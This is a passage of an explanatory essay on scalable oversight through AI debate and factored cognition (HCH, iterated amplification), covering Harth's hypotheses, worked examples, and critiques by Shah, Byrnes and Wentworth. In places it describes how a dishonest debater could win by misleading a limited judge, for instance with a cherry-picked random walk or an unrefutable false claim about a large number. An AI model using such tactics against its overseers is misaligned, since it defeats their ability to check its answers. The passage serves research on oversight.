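The hypothesis holds for a question if the correct answer is in D_h, the set of statements that the first debater can explain down to things the judge can verify. Harth's definitions do not determine which answers are in D_h. To find out, one has to search actual explanations for statements that might stay too hard for the judge however the first debater explains them. Mathematics is the easiest place to start because mathematicians already write out their steps.

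### A proof in linear algebra

In January 2021 Harth used the exercise about the linear map T to show how a debate could handle a proof whose vocabulary the judge doesn't know. T acts on R⁷, the space of lists of seven real numbers, and the exercise is to prove that T² + T + I is not nilpotent (applying it repeatedly never turns every vector into zero). The full proof also uses eigenvectors, which are nonzero vectors that T only multiplies by a number, and eigenvalues, which are those numbers.

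Harth's first version, before he nested it, had seven claims:

| Claim | What the judge needs |
|---|---|
| **1.** T has a real eigenvalue λ with a nonzero eigenvector v. | A theorem she can look up |
| **2.** (T² + T + I)v = (λ² + λ + 1)v | What it means to apply and add maps |
| **3.** λ² + λ + 1 = (λ + ½)² + ¾ | School algebra |
| **4.** Let α = (λ + ½)² + ¾. Then α > 0. | That a square is never negative |
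| **5.** Claims 2 to 4 imply that (T² + T + I)v = αv > 0. | Ease with equations |
| **6.** Claim 5 implies that (T² + T + I)ᵏv = αᵏv > 0 for every k. | Repeated multiplication |
| **7.** Claims 1 to 6 imply that T² + T + I is not nilpotent. | The meaning of "nilpotent" |

Claim 3 requires no linear algebra, and claims 4 and 6 require almost none. Harth thought that only claims 2 and 7 would require explaining ideas from the field. An example makes claim 2 manageable. If T doubles v, then T² turns v into 4v, and 4v + 2v + v is 7v, which matches 2² + 2 + 1.

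In the nested version, claims 2 to 5 move below the statement that a suitable α exists, and claim 6 moves below the final implication. If a judge can verify all seven original claims, the answer is already in D(1), so hiding complexity by nesting may add a layer.

Claims 5 and 6 should say that the product is *not equal* to zero, as Harth's original solution did, rather than greater than zero. The vector v could be (−1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), and 7v would then be (−7, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), which is not greater than zero in any useful sense. With that correction, claim 5 also has to cite claim 1, because only claim 1 rules out v = 0. A mathematician corrects such errors while reading and may not notice them. But a second debater would point to claim 5, and a judge who took it literally could not verify it, so the first debater would lose despite having a true answer and a proof whose idea is sound.

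The number seven matters only in claim 1, which relies on the theorem that every linear map on a real space of odd dimension has an eigenvalue. Harth remarked that 1,439,995 dimensions would have done just as well. The result is false in two dimensions. Let T rotate the plane by 120 degrees. For any vector v, the vectors v, Tv and T²v point in three evenly spaced directions and add to zero, so T² + T + I sends every vector to zero. A first debater who defended the exercise for the plane could get every other claim right but would have to lie in claim 1.

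A judge who looks up the theorem trusts a textbook. If she would rather not rely on one, the first debater can say that the eigenvalues of T are the roots of a polynomial of degree seven. This polynomial is negative far out on one side and positive far out on the other, so it must cross zero somewhere.

### Theorems with and without proofs

Harth pointed to formal proof systems as evidence that following an argument takes only a limited set of skills. In such a system, each line of a proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a few fixed rules. The best-known rule allows one to infer q from p and "if p, then q". Here is a proof of r with five lines:

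1. p (axiom)
2. If p, then q (axiom)
3. q (from 1 and 2)
4. If q, then r (axiom)
5. r (from 3 and 4)

To turn this proof into a debate tree, the first debater explains r with lines 3 and 4 and the statement that they imply r. She explains line 3 the same way, with lines 1 and 2. If the judge can verify the three axioms and the two implications, q is in D(1) and r is in D(2). The same construction works for a proof of any finite length. Each line is at most one level above the highest-level line it uses, so a theorem with a proof of n lines is in D(n) or an earlier level.

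Every provable theorem therefore qualifies if the judge accepts the axioms and can check each step in context. The second condition is harder to meet, because the rule is obvious when p is a single letter, but p may stand for a formula that fills a page or a short sentence that relies on 300 pages of definitions. In the very long proof that Irving and colleagues imagined, one such step derives Lemma 23.8 from Theorem 14.2 by Definition 17.6.

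Some truths may have no finite proof. Harth mentioned the open problem of whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the answer is no, some even number is a counterexample, and a finite check of the primes below it explains why. If the answer is yes, the judge can confirm as many cases as she likes (4 = 2 + 2, 6 = 3 + 3), but no finite list of cases implies that the pattern always holds, so the first debater needs a general reason. If there is no such reason that the judge could accept, "yes" is true but outside D_h.

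If a computer program could list everything the judge can verify, D_h must either miss some truths of arithmetic or contain falsehoods. The program could then also work out D(1), D(2) and so on, and so list all of D_h, but Kurt Gödel's work in the 1930s implies that no program can list exactly the true statements of arithmetic.

### Long computations

A computation already consists of small steps. Debaters can halve it repeatedly, as they did with the range of primes and the list of bank transactions, until the judge has only one step to check. Irving and colleagues proposed this for simulations.

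Each statement in such a debate has to describe the state of the computation at some moment, so the state must be small enough to write down. Debaters can sometimes get around this limit by dividing the answer into parts. A reader of Harth's post on hiding complexity gave the example of comparing two long strings of zeros and ones, f(a) and f(b), digit by digit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. Computing both strings before combining them produces intermediate results as long as the answer. Harth replied that one can instead split the answer into its first and second halves. In a debate, the splitting can continue until the dispute is about a single digit. The first debater can then say that digit 412,006 of the answer is 1 because that digit is 1 in f(a) and 0 in f(b), and nobody has to display either string. Whether this helps depends on f, because if one digit of f(a) depends on all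 the others, explaining it may take as much work as explaining the whole string.

Chance causes a different problem. Suppose a walker tosses a coin 100 times and takes one step to the right for heads and one to the left for tails. The first debater claims that a typical walk ends 100 steps to the right, and presents one that does. Nobody can object to any single step, since each had a probability of one half, but the probability of ending 100 steps to the right is about one in 10³⁰. The debater falsely implies that a walk made of ordinary steps must be ordinary, and a judge without training in probability might accept this.

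For coin tosses, an honest debater can explain the answer by counting the possible sequences, which shows that the walker ends within 20 steps of the start about 96% of the time. A noisy weather simulation may have no such shortcut. Fixing the random numbers in advance makes it an ordinary computation, but then the debate settles only what happens in that one run. Irving and colleagues suggested that an honest debater could sometimes expose a very unlikely run by pointing to a quantity that changes implausibly, such as the share of steps to the right. They didn't think such a quantity always exists, and they left open how to debate random processes.

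Averages are easier to explain recursively. Repeatedly halving the data reduces a dispute about the average of a million measurements to a dispute about one measurement after about twenty explanations, but the judge has to understand which measurements belong to each half. This is simple if the measurements are ordered by date, but much harder if one half is "the patients with an atypical response".

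### Claims about a document

Irving and colleagues proposed that when a question is about a text the judge has no time to read, debaters should reveal small parts of it. Debaters could do the same, they suggested, when the answer is long, such as a 100-page summary of what is known about quantitative easing. They added that this works only if debaters cannot falsify what they reveal.

Suppose the question is whether a 512-page contract promises a refund. If it does, the first debater quotes the clause. If it doesn't, no quotation proves this, but she can claim that pages 1 to 256 contain no such promise and that pages 257 to 512 don't either. The second debater picks one half, which she splits in the same way, and after nine such explanations the judge reads a single page.

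The same method can answer questions like "What is the best article about cats?", which Irving and colleagues gave as an example of a question about the whole internet. In their game, the opponent names a better article. In Harth's game, the opponent can only point to a claim, so the first debater must divide all other articles into groups and claim that each group contains nothing better. With a billion articles, about thirty explanations narrow the search to one rival, which the judge compares with the first debater's choice.

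Splitting a text works well only if each page can be read on its own. Suppose page 212 of the contract says that the seller will "restore the Balance" to unhappy customers, and page 3 defines "Balance" as the price paid. A judge who reads only page 212 would not know that it promises a refund. An honest debater would have to bring in the definition, and in a badly written contract any page may depend on any other. If the question is whether a novel's narrator is lying, the evidence may be eight passages that each seem innocent on their own. The first debater can quote all eight, but the judge then has to verify that together they imply a lie and that nothing elsewhere in the book provides an innocent explanation. Experiments with reading-comprehension questions have since tested how judges perform when they cannot read the full text.

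### Observations the judge cannot make

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a simple kind of factual dispute. On their website, two people saw a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about which it was to a judge who could not see it. Each debater could reveal one pixel. In their example of how a debate might go, the honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar replies that it is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player points out that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle, and the argument narrows until they disagree about the colour of one pixel. In informal play, lying was extremely difficult. One pixel each was enough because a player who doesn't use her pixel to disprove a claim about a colour in effect concedes it.

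*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* contains a more abstract version. In it, the world is a list of elementary features, and the judge can check any one of them per debate. The debaters only make true claims about features, because a false one would risk exposure. The judge knows how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on what she hears, but she will only hear about a limited number of features.

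The form of the debate can determine which answer wins. In an invented example, ten lamps are each on or off with equal probability, and eight are on. The judge hears reports on four lamps, two from each debater. One debater says that eight lamps are on and reports two that are. The other says five and reports the two that are off. The judge expects half of the remaining six to be on, so she estimates five and the wrong answer wins, even though all four reports are true. In Harth's game, the first debater instead lists the state of all ten lamps and adds that eight are on. The second debater picks one of these statements, and the judge verifies it by looking at one lamp or checking the count. If she can look at any lamp, the answer is in D(1). With 1,024 lamps, repeatedly halving the set to reach a single lamp takes ten explanations.

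Debate runs into difficulty when the judge cannot observe the relevant facts. Irving and colleagues noted that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. Most empirical questions depend partly on such hidden facts. For example, the first debater might claim that it was 31 degrees in a certain town at noon on a day in 1950. The debater can cite a logbook, which the judge can read, but must also claim that the logbook is accurate. To support that claim, the debater can cite another document saying that the thermometer passed a test in 1949. Sooner or later, the argument depends on the honesty or care of someone the judge has to trust. If the judge requires near certainty, the chain of claims never ends in something she can verify.

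The first debater can retreat to the claim that the surviving evidence makes 31 degrees likely, but then she has to defend how she combines the evidence. Irving and colleagues suggested that debaters should state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstates it. One debater could also summarise all the evidence and let the other challenge any part of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly when the pieces of evidence combine by something as simple as addition, and were unsure about other cases.

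Suppose the odds that a patient has a disease are 1 to 6, and three test results, assumed to be independent, multiply them by 4, 3 and 2. The odds become 24 to 6, or 80%. The judge can check each number or the arithmetic. But if the third test largely repeats the first, its factor should be close to 1, and the probability falls to about 67%. Whether the tests are independent is an empirical question, often harder to answer than what each test showed.

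### What experts see

A radiologist may see a tumour on a scan and be unable to say how she knows. In an earlier post on intuition, Harth argued that people speak of intuition in such cases, when they cannot explain a result afterwards, but that the brain's workings are hidden in ordinary thought too. Someone who reads "5·8", for example, thinks of 40 without observing any calculation. He called the operations a person can perform in one such step "cognitive primitives", and people differ greatly in which ones they have.

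An explanation can sometimes replace a missing primitive with several that the judge already has. In Harth's example, a computer scientist knows at once that 2¹⁰ is 1,024, while other people have to work it out by repeated doubling. For them, the answer follows from 2⁹ = 512 and 512·2 = 1,024, and 2⁹ = 512 follows from 2⁸ = 256 in the same way. Debaters can also replace a grandmaster's feeling that White is winning, at least if they have unlimited ability, by playing out the position until the judge sees a checkmate.

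Nobody has written down a comparable chain for the scan, but a powerful debater might find one. She could measure the edges and brightness of the shadow and claim that such measurements indicate a tumour, or she could cite a neural network that classifies scans. The network's output comes from a long computation, so a debate about it can end at a single multiplication. In either case, the judge still has to accept that the measurements or the network are reliable for patients like this one, which again depends on observations. A biopsy, if someone performs it, would bypass the perception.

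If no replacement exists, the judge has to acquire the skill herself. Harth thought that new primitives usually come from talent and from seeing a great many examples. He mentioned the popular claim that mastering a field takes 10,000 hours, which he thought was probably not literally true, and said that spending anywhere near that long is not feasible during a debate. Choosing an expert as the judge extends the range of explainable answers, but only as far as existing human expertise.

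### Value judgements

Irving and colleagues expected some readers to believe that debate works for telling cats from dogs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions. Suppose the question is whether a town should close a small clinic. The first debater can list facts, such as that forty patients would have to travel two hours and that the money saved would pay for a school nurse. The whole moral disagreement is then about whether these facts imply that the clinic should stay open.

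A debater can explain a moral answer with a principle, perhaps that a town should not make ill people much worse off to make healthy people slightly better off, and with facts about who gains and who loses. The facts may raise the same problems as any other empirical claim. But the judge either finds the principle convincing or asks for another principle beneath it, and the explanations have to stop somewhere. One judge may accept the principle at once, while another accepts an opposing one just as firmly. If there is one correct answer, at least one of them is sure of something false.

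Harth's model assumes that every statement is true or false, so it leaves this problem to whoever decides what the correct answer is. One could define the correct answer as what the judge would conclude, by her own standards, after thinking long enough. Christiano tried to capture this kind of considered judgement with HCH. But the judge cannot observe what she would conclude from thinking she has not done, and her present reaction may be a prejudice that she would give up. Irving and colleagues asked whether debate could correct people's mistaken moral sentiments. They proposed an experiment in which researchers would choose questions on which people who answer alone tend to be biased, and measure whether the bias shrinks as the debate grows from one step to two or three.

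### Context that accumulates

In all these cases, the first debater tries to divide a hard statement into easier ones. But the easier statements may depend on everything she said to reach them, and Harth relied on hiding complexity to keep that context small.

Explanations can keep simplifying the content of a statement without ever making it easy enough to verify, because each layer also adds context that the judge has to remember. As a toy example, suppose a statement starts with a difficulty of 8 and the judge can verify anything with a difficulty of 1 or less. Each layer halves the difficulty of the content but adds a fixed amount for the context. If each layer adds 0.1, the total difficulties after one to four layers are 4.1, 2.2, 1.3 and 0.9, so the judge can verify the statements at the fourth layer. If each layer adds 0.2, the totals are 4.2, 2.4, 1.6 and 1.3, followed by a minimum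 of 1.25 at the fifth layer. The difficulty rises from the sixth layer on, so the judge can't verify the statements at any layer.

The first debater can make judging easier by choosing explanations whose parts need few outside terms, but it is unknown whether she can always do so. Irving and colleagues imagined a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can understand only three consecutive statements at a time. In the complexity model, this limit does not reduce the judge's power if each statement can be long enough to include what the next step needs. But they thought that people judging under this limit might be weaker or make more mistakes.

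### Byrnes's objection and Harth's estimates

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who focuses on the brain's algorithms, doubted that understanding divides into pieces at all. In a comment on Harth's post about hiding complexity, he described a person's understanding as a huge number of small routines running in parallel. Most are inactive most of the time, and each becomes active when it detects a particular kind of situation.

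Byrnes's example was the rule that Python code runs the same on Windows and on a Mac. The rule is not strictly true, but a programmer can use it safely because she remembers the exceptions when she sees a file path, code that draws windows and buttons, or a call to the operating system. Byrnes compared this to a meeting in which someone stays silent until a colleague proposes an idea that she tried last week without success. Factored cognition, he wrote, is like presenting a report and leaving the room, so she is no longer there to mention something she knows if it becomes important later. He was sceptical that people could get very far this way and described himself as cautiously pessimistic.

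His objection applies most directly to schemes like HCH, in which each person sees one subquestion. In a debate, the second debater knows the whole argument. If a program contains a file path that fails on a Mac, she can steer the debate towards the claim that the program runs the same on both systems. But the objection still applies when that claim is true. The first debater then has to explain that the file paths, the windows and buttons, and the system calls are all fine, and that nothing else could go wrong. An experienced programmer is confident that nothing else could go wrong because she noticed nothing suspicious. A judge without that experience wouldn't recognize a problem, so she learns nothing from not noticing one. The first debater could go through a single program line by line, but for a rule about medicine or politics, there may be no complete list of exceptions to go through.

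Harth told Byrnes that he had reached similar conclusions by a different route, but that a problem need not be unsolvable. By January 2021 he thought that debate was much less vulnerable to the problem than HCH. He argued that a judge only has to understand arguments, which seems to require a bounded set of skills. He cited formal logic and the way people follow mathematical proofs as support, and said that no similarly bounded set of skills is enough to find a proof.

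The argument is strongest for proofs. A few rules of inference do not enable a judge to recognise a tumour or to know that she has heard every relevant exception. Irving and colleagues had also suggested that some arguments may need ways of reasoning that people have not yet discovered. A judge who does not know probability theory may be unable to weigh evidence correctly, however many small steps she is given. A debater would first have to convince her that the theory is sound. More advanced arguments might depend on methods equally unfamiliar to everyone alive today, and debaters may be unable to justify those methods in terms people accept. Harth acknowledged that debaters can only write their explanations down and cannot place them in the judge's memory. He called how much this limit matters a very hard question.

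He had not come across an argument that debate could not work in principle, and he was about 80% confident that it would not fail because of fundamental problems, meaning problems that affect even Ideal Debate. The 80% covers both futures in which debate succeeds and futures in which it fails for practical reasons. He had just read with some dismay about one such reason, the honest debater's difficulty in finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument. He noted that the figure was inflated because a practical failure might come first and hide a fundamental one.

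Harth thought the probability might be more like 60% for Ideal Debate itself, with the practical problems set aside, and he added that nobody could test this. Together, the two figures imply a 40% chance that debate has a fundamental flaw, and in half of those cases practical problems would stop debate before anyone found the flaw. He did not say which judge or set of questions he had in mind, though his hypothesis depends on both.

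## Having an explanation and finding one, 2020 to 2022

Harth was much more pessimistic about HCH, the imagined tree of people who pass subquestions to one another, than about debate. Both schemes break hard questions into easy ones, but Harth rejected the common view that they depend on a single Factored Cognition Hypothesis. Ideal Debate needs a good explanation to exist, whereas HCH needs people who don't know the answer to find such an explanation.

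He compared the first debater to a professor, who knows the answer and picks the statements that demonstrate it most cleanly. A person in an HCH tree is more like a student who has never seen the problem and asks subquestions to try to work it out. Both would split a multiplication in much the same way. But to show that there are infinitely many primes, the professor starts by constructing a new prime from any finite set of primes, and few students who hadn't seen the proof would think to ask whether that is possible.

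### A hypothesis for HCH

HCH is really a family of schemes. One has to specify the person and her working conditions (h), how long she has (t), and what kind of messages she can exchange with the people below her (ℓ). Harth's hypothesis for HCH is then simply

**HCH with parameters h, t and ℓ can solve every question in Q.**

This definition restates what one wants to know, and he called it trivial. An earlier version of his post had a more detailed definition, which he withdrew because he concluded it couldn't be done right. In Ideal Debate, the human makes a decision only at the end, so a model can represent her with a single number, the difficulty of the last statement. In HCH, she decides how to split every question, so a model that left out her thinking would have nothing to describe.

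The HCH hypothesis nearly implies the debate hypothesis. Harth argued that a person in the tree who answers responsibly must regard the replies she received, together with her own reasoning, as an explanation of her answer, because otherwise she risks giving a false one. A first debater could present the same explanation to a judge with the same abilities. The explanation might still fail in debate if the person in the tree relied on a hunch she could not verify. The reverse implication is much weaker, because a debater may be able to present an explanation that nobody in the tree would think of.

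Harth summed up the relationship in a formula that he considered almost fair:

**Ideal Debate = HCH + a decomposition oracle.**

An oracle is an imaginary device that always gives the right answer to one kind of question. This one tells each person in the tree the best way to split her question. The student with the primes problem would receive the professor's subquestions and only have to answer those. Beth Barnes described trained debaters similarly in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. In amplification, a model imitates the whole tree, while two debaters have it "in their heads" and follow a single path.

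Even with the oracle, each scheme contains a step that nobody can split further. In debate, the judge must verify the last statement, and in HCH, a person must solve her problem using the replies she gets. Harth suggested asking how quickly that step gets harder as the original question does. If the question is the balance of a bank account after many transactions, the step barely gets harder in either scheme, because halving the list is an obvious move. If the question is a difficult theorem, the judge might still manage to verify one line while the person in HCH had no hope of choosing the right lemma.

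### One easy explanation among 10,000

An exercise in Harth's first post about Ideal Debate shows how much the two hypotheses can differ. A person in an HCH tree can look at 100 explanations of the correct answer, drawn at random from all that exist. She succeeds if the difficulties of the statements in at least one of them add up to at most 100. (The exercise doesn't use the scale on which 1 is the most the judge can manage.) The reader has to invent a Cognition Space in which she will probably fail even though a simple explanation exists.

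Suppose the answer has N explanations, each made up of one fact and the statement that this fact implies the answer. In one explanation, the fact and the statement each have a difficulty of 5, so the total is 10. In all the others, each has a difficulty of 500, so the total is 1,000. Her chance of drawing the easy one is 100/N, which is 10% for N = 1,000, 1% for N = 10,000, and 0.01% for N = 1,000,000. An ideal first debater searches all N explanations and uses the easy one every time.

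Harth called this a crude way to model not knowing the answer. People don't draw ideas at random, and a trained mathematician would try the promising ones first. The exercise also ignores the rest of the tree, which contains other people the person can ask. If the person asks 100 others to draw 100 explanations each, the chance that at least one finds the easy explanation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If they divide the 10,000 explanations among themselves, they are certain to find it. In December 2020 Harth answered "Who knows" to the question of whether HCH would eventually reach a correct proof, though he recognised that it could make false starts and still succeed.

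### The alternating problem

By January 2021 he had reasons to think that it often wouldn't. He had concluded that ordinary thinking already consists largely of decomposition. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in her head splits the problem into 10·17 and 2·17, then adds 170 and 34. So if HCH is less capable than a person who thinks for a very long time, the reason can't be that only HCH splits problems.

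Harth therefore compared someone at the top of an HCH tree, who has an hour, with someone who thinks about the same problem for a hundred years. The long thinker can alternate between asking and answering questions millions of times, and each answer can change what she asks next. The person in the tree gets much better answers but has few chances to react to them in an hour. Harth called this the alternating problem.

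How serious this problem is depends on how much each reply helps. Let d be the difficulty of a question and y the progress someone has made on it, so that she solves it once y reaches d. If each reply contributed a fixed fraction c of d, about 1/c replies would be enough, however hard the question. Harth called this "clearly nuts" and gave three mathematical problems to show why. Someone who has to write 1/(a + bi) in the form c + di is almost done once she asks how to make the denominator real. Someone working on the exercise about T² + T + I gets only a little further by asking what "nilpotent" means. Someone who wants to know whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes makes almost no progress by asking for the smallest proven gap between primes.

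He found it more plausible that a reply adds a fraction of the progress made so far, because people who understand a problem better ask better questions. In one of his examples, Carla wants to join a video call but has no microphone. Only after considering several ways to get one does she realise that her phone has one, and then she asks whether the software runs on a phone. If f(t) is her progress after t questions,

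f(t) = f(t − 1) + c·f(t − 1), and so f(t) = (1 + c)ᵗ if she starts at 1.

Suppose c is 0.1 and a person in the tree has time to ask 30 questions in her hour. Her progress reaches 1.1³⁰, or about 17.4. To answer a question with a difficulty of 20, she would have to ask 32, so she can't answer it even if every reply is perfect. Adding more people underneath her doesn't help, because the limit is on how many replies she can use. The tree can therefore only answer questions up to some level of difficulty.

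Harth supposed that the long thinker might gain only a thousandth as much from each question, since she spends a few seconds on it. She would need about 28,600 questions to reach 17.4, but she has a hundred years to ask them. After a million questions, the formula gives about 10⁴³. That number is not a literal estimate, because the formula assumes that c never falls. People who work on hard problems get stuck, and Harth noted that real progress comes in jumps. The argument requires only the weaker claim that good questions depend on earlier answers, so that limiting the number of exchanges also limits what a person can solve.

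She could try to get around the cap by asking the tree what to ask next, but Harth saw no reason to expect a good answer. If useful questions emerge from answering less useful ones, finding the perfect questions in advance is about as hard as solving the problem. For example, he began his own series by writing posts called "Target systems" and "Dependency Graphs", and found out only by writing them that they answered the wrong questions.

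Debate avoids this problem because the judge never has to think of a question. The first debater does all the searching and chooses which explanations the judge sees. Harth wrote that the process should work on either assumption about how much a reply helps, provided the subquestions are the best possible from the start. This removes an objection to debate, but it doesn't establish that the explanations exist.

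### The translation problem

Harth's other obstacle for HCH is that people in the tree can exchange only text, or whatever format the scheme uses. If a subtree spends 1,000 hours on a question, the person who asked it gets a message, but she doesn't understand the subject as she would if she had spent those hours on it herself. For instance, she can't learn a skill that takes many examples to learn.

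Text also loses things whose importance nobody has noticed yet. Harth believed that Ideal Debate had started as a footnote in his own work. If someone in a subtree had come up with it while answering a narrower question, she might well have left it out of her reply, and nobody above her would have missed it. For the same reason, it is hard to ask for advice halfway through a problem. "What is the best way to think about this?" is easy to send at the beginning, but later it has to come with everything the person has worked out in the meantime. That is hard to write down, and sending it gives up much of the independence that factored cognition is supposed to provide.

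A variant called strong HCH lets people return to the same helpers and refer other helpers to them. (Harth's series had used a simpler version, called weak HCH. These names are unrelated to Shah's Weak and Strong Factored Cognition, discussed below.) Harth thought strong HCH would help with missing context and not much else. He suspected that working out how to split a problem might be most of the work, and that this part mostly can't be split. When he gets stuck, he wrote, he wants his brain to show him another angle rather than solve a subproblem for him.

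Debate avoids only some of this, because debaters also have to write. But a debater who knows where the argument is going can decide what the judge needs to know, while a person in HCH often has to describe her problem before she knows which details matter.

Harth tentatively concluded that HCH would not be superintelligent. He was also 85% confident that Ought, using a structure like strong HCH, would not manage something roughly equivalent to solving the hardest exercise in a textbook if every participant was new to the material and had at most 30 minutes. Before he wrote the series, he would have said between 50% and 60%.

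### Weak and Strong Factored Cognition

Rohin Shah drew a similar distinction in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the post where Demski proposed his game of defeaters. **Weak Factored Cognition** is the claim that every correct answer has a tree that a human can check. **Strong Factored Cognition** adds that the human can find the tree herself.

Debate needs only the weak claim, because it leaves the search for an explanation to the debaters. Shah pointed out that this requires less of people and more of the AI systems. Iterated amplification needs the strong claim, because its training signal comes from a human who splits the questions and combines the answers. Treating HCH as the standard for a very good answer also requires the strong claim.

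Weak Factored Cognition corresponds to Harth's hypothesis for Ideal Debate, and Strong Factored Cognition to his hypothesis for HCH. They are not quite the same claims:

| | Shah | Harth |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any question | A chosen set Q and a particular human h |
| What the tree contains | Questions and their answers | Statements, including a separate one for each inference |
| What people must achieve without debaters | The human finds the tree | HCH gives the right answer within t and ℓ |

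The difference in scope matters most. Demski's question about Plato's lunch could refute Shah's weak claim, depending on what counts as the correct answer, but Harth's hypothesis could still hold for every question in algebra. The last row also matters because an HCH tree that reaches a correct answer by luck satisfies Harth's condition for that question, although nobody has found a tree that supports the answer.

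The distinction also affects the strength of older objections. In *Intuition*, another post in his series, Harth discussed an argument that Shah had described on a podcast as an intuition against the Factored Cognition Hypothesis. It concerns geniuses such as the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who could solve a very difficult problem at once, apparently without solving smaller ones first. A tree of ordinary people might never find such an answer, which is a reason to doubt the strong claim but hardly the weak one, because other mathematicians later proved many of Ramanujan's formulas step by step.

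### Brute force

Shah mentioned one way the weak claim might imply the strong one. If a suitable tree exists, people could look for it by trying every possible tree. Whether this counts depends on how much computation one allows.

Harth did not allow decompositions that try everything. Shah, summarising the series for the Alignment Newsletter, understood the reason to be that the decompositions HCH relies on should reduce or hide complexity, and trying everything does neither. Harth accepted this part of the summary. He also objected on practical grounds, because a trained model can approximate an exponentially large tree only to the extent that there is a way to get the same results with less computation. He considered this a hard limit and was unwilling to idealise it away.

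Shah was not convinced. Iterated amplification is supposed to approximate a massive tree, perhaps with 2¹⁰⁰ people, or about 10³⁰. He didn't expect reasoning on that scale, or even among a billion people, to look like one person's thinking, and he thought methods closer to brute force would become much more feasible. A tree in which everyone asks two others reaches that size at a depth of 99, so a model that learned perfectly from each round of amplification would need 99 rounds. Shah guessed that imperfect learning might require 100 times as many rounds, which still seemed reasonable to him.

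But even 2¹⁰⁰ people cannot search everything. Suppose every statement has 10,000 possible explanations with three statements each. Each layer then multiplies the number of statements by 30,000. Six layers contain about 7 × 10²⁶ statements, which the people could cover by examining one each, but seven layers contain about 2 × 10³¹, which is too many. People would have to discard most branches early, and that takes some of the judgement about promising questions that Harth thought they would lack.

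The disagreement is therefore partly about what trained models can learn. Shah's 99 rounds take little compute only if the model can learn to reproduce the results of a tree that doubles in size with each round. Some problems have a shortcut, as did the toy tasks on which Christiano and colleagues tested amplification, but a search with no pattern to learn may not. Both arguments matter for real debaters but not for Ideal Debate, whose first debater can by definition search everything.

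Harth asked Shah whether amplification could then succeed even if no experiment with people ever did. Shah agreed it could. He didn't expect a small number of people to solve hard textbook exercises without additional tricks, such as reusing earlier answers or letting a program choose the decomposition. He doubted that Ought had expected this either. He thought Ought looked for experiments whose success would support a case for safety, so their failure would not show that factored cognition cannot work. Harth's 85% prediction could therefore come true without resolving much of their disagreement.

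### Wentworth's rant and the replies

In 2022 another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, published what he called an uncharitable rant about problem factorization. He warned that it expressed his intuitions, not his considered view. He described HCH as an infinite bureaucracy and said that anyone who has worked in a company with more than a dozen employees knows that people are bad at dividing up intellectual work. He suspected that the idea appealed mainly to researchers just out of university.

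Wentworth's main experimental evidence was a relay that Ought had run. The first participant worked on a programming puzzle from Project Euler for a few minutes and wrote her thoughts in a shared document. The next participant continued from there, and so on. One participant said that people spent most of their time catching up and kept repeating one another's work. Eventually someone, usually the same person, would ignore the document and solve the whole puzzle in a single turn. Wentworth thought this account broadly matched Ought's own report.

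Shah had predicted this result before anyone played. He expected the harder puzzles to remain unsolved unless one of the players could solve them alone in the time allowed, and he would have been considerably more optimistic with 30 minutes per person. The relay illustrates the translation problem. It is weak evidence against HCH, because the players worked in a line and had no helpers to question. It is not evidence against the debate hypothesis, because the puzzles have solutions that an expert can explain, even though the players failed to find them in short turns.

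Wentworth also gave the example of a business owner who wants a contract. She doesn't know the law, and her lawyer doesn't know exactly what she needs. He expected an owner who was also an expert on contracts to write a much better one than the two could together. In Ideal Debate, the first debater would work out the best contract, and the owner would only have to verify a claim about it. The example is a problem for debate only if no series of explanations could make clear to her what a clause means for her business.

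Wentworth later wrote in the discussion that using factorization as the main strategy for making AI safe requires splitting nearly every subproblem, and a single one that people can't split may ruin the result. This applies to debate as well, since one branch that ends in an unverifiable statement makes a whole debate tree fail. However, an ideal debater can switch to another tree that avoids the bad branch, while people in HCH may not know that such a tree exists. Wentworth granted that markets and production lines divide up work successfully, and he was more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world.

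Most replies were about whether HCH would behave like a human organisation. Wei Dai objected that economists blame firms' inefficiency largely on their members' conflicting interests, whereas the people in an HCH tree are copies with the same aims. Wentworth answered that coordination is hard even among people who agree, because they don't know one another's costs. A commenter gave an example from his shared house during the pandemic. The residents had spent hours every week negotiating what each of them could do, until they agreed that anyone could take any risk and pay the house $1 for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. Even though they trusted one another to report honestly, the price saved them a great deal of negotiation. Wei Dai agreed that prices help in such cases, but pointed out that an endless supply of free labour might be enough to do all the negotiating HCH needs.

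Shah argued that HCH has advantages over any bureaucracy. If the same model fills every position, its developers have to work out only once how the copies should cooperate, while a company has to teach each employee. Wentworth accepted this but thought somebody should then test it on people right away. He was less convinced that the tree's size was an advantage, because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Shah imagined that a group of copies of himself would do far better than he could alone, provided they had time to develop their methods. Wentworth also imagined his own copies doing fine, but mainly because they would use few of the copies available.

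Wentworth's most distinctive worry applies even if everyone in the tree is unselfish and competent. Suppose someone far down the tree ignores her subquestion and replies with a gripping argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. People pass gripping messages on. In an enormous tree, many such messages compete at every level, and the one that reaches the top has survived because people repeat it, whether or not it is true. In Ideal Debate, no messages travel upwards, so this selection cannot happen, although a dishonest first debater can still look for the judge's mistakes.

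## Debaters of limited power, from obfuscated arguments to the work of 2026

Harth's theorem assumes that the debaters can search through every explanation of every statement. Harth pointed out in December 2020 that the theorem fails without this assumption. A weaker first debater may miss the best explanation, so she can defend fewer statements. A weaker second debater may fail to point to the worst statement, so the first debater can win with more statements. Harth wasn't sure whether the two effects cancel out. He added that the debaters are always equally able because one system plays both sides.

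Equal ability is not enough, as an example with a large number shows. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each about 300 digits long, and suppose the smaller one ends in 7. The statement "the smaller prime factor of x ends in 7" then has a simple explanation, which gives the two primes and claims that their product is x. But nobody knows an efficient way to factor such a number, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this. A realistic first debater cannot defend the statement, because she cannot find its explanation. She can, however, defend the false statement that x is prime, because a realistic second debater cannot refute her. The debaters' limits therefore both remove true answers and add false ones, and these effects don't cancel out.

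### Obfuscated arguments

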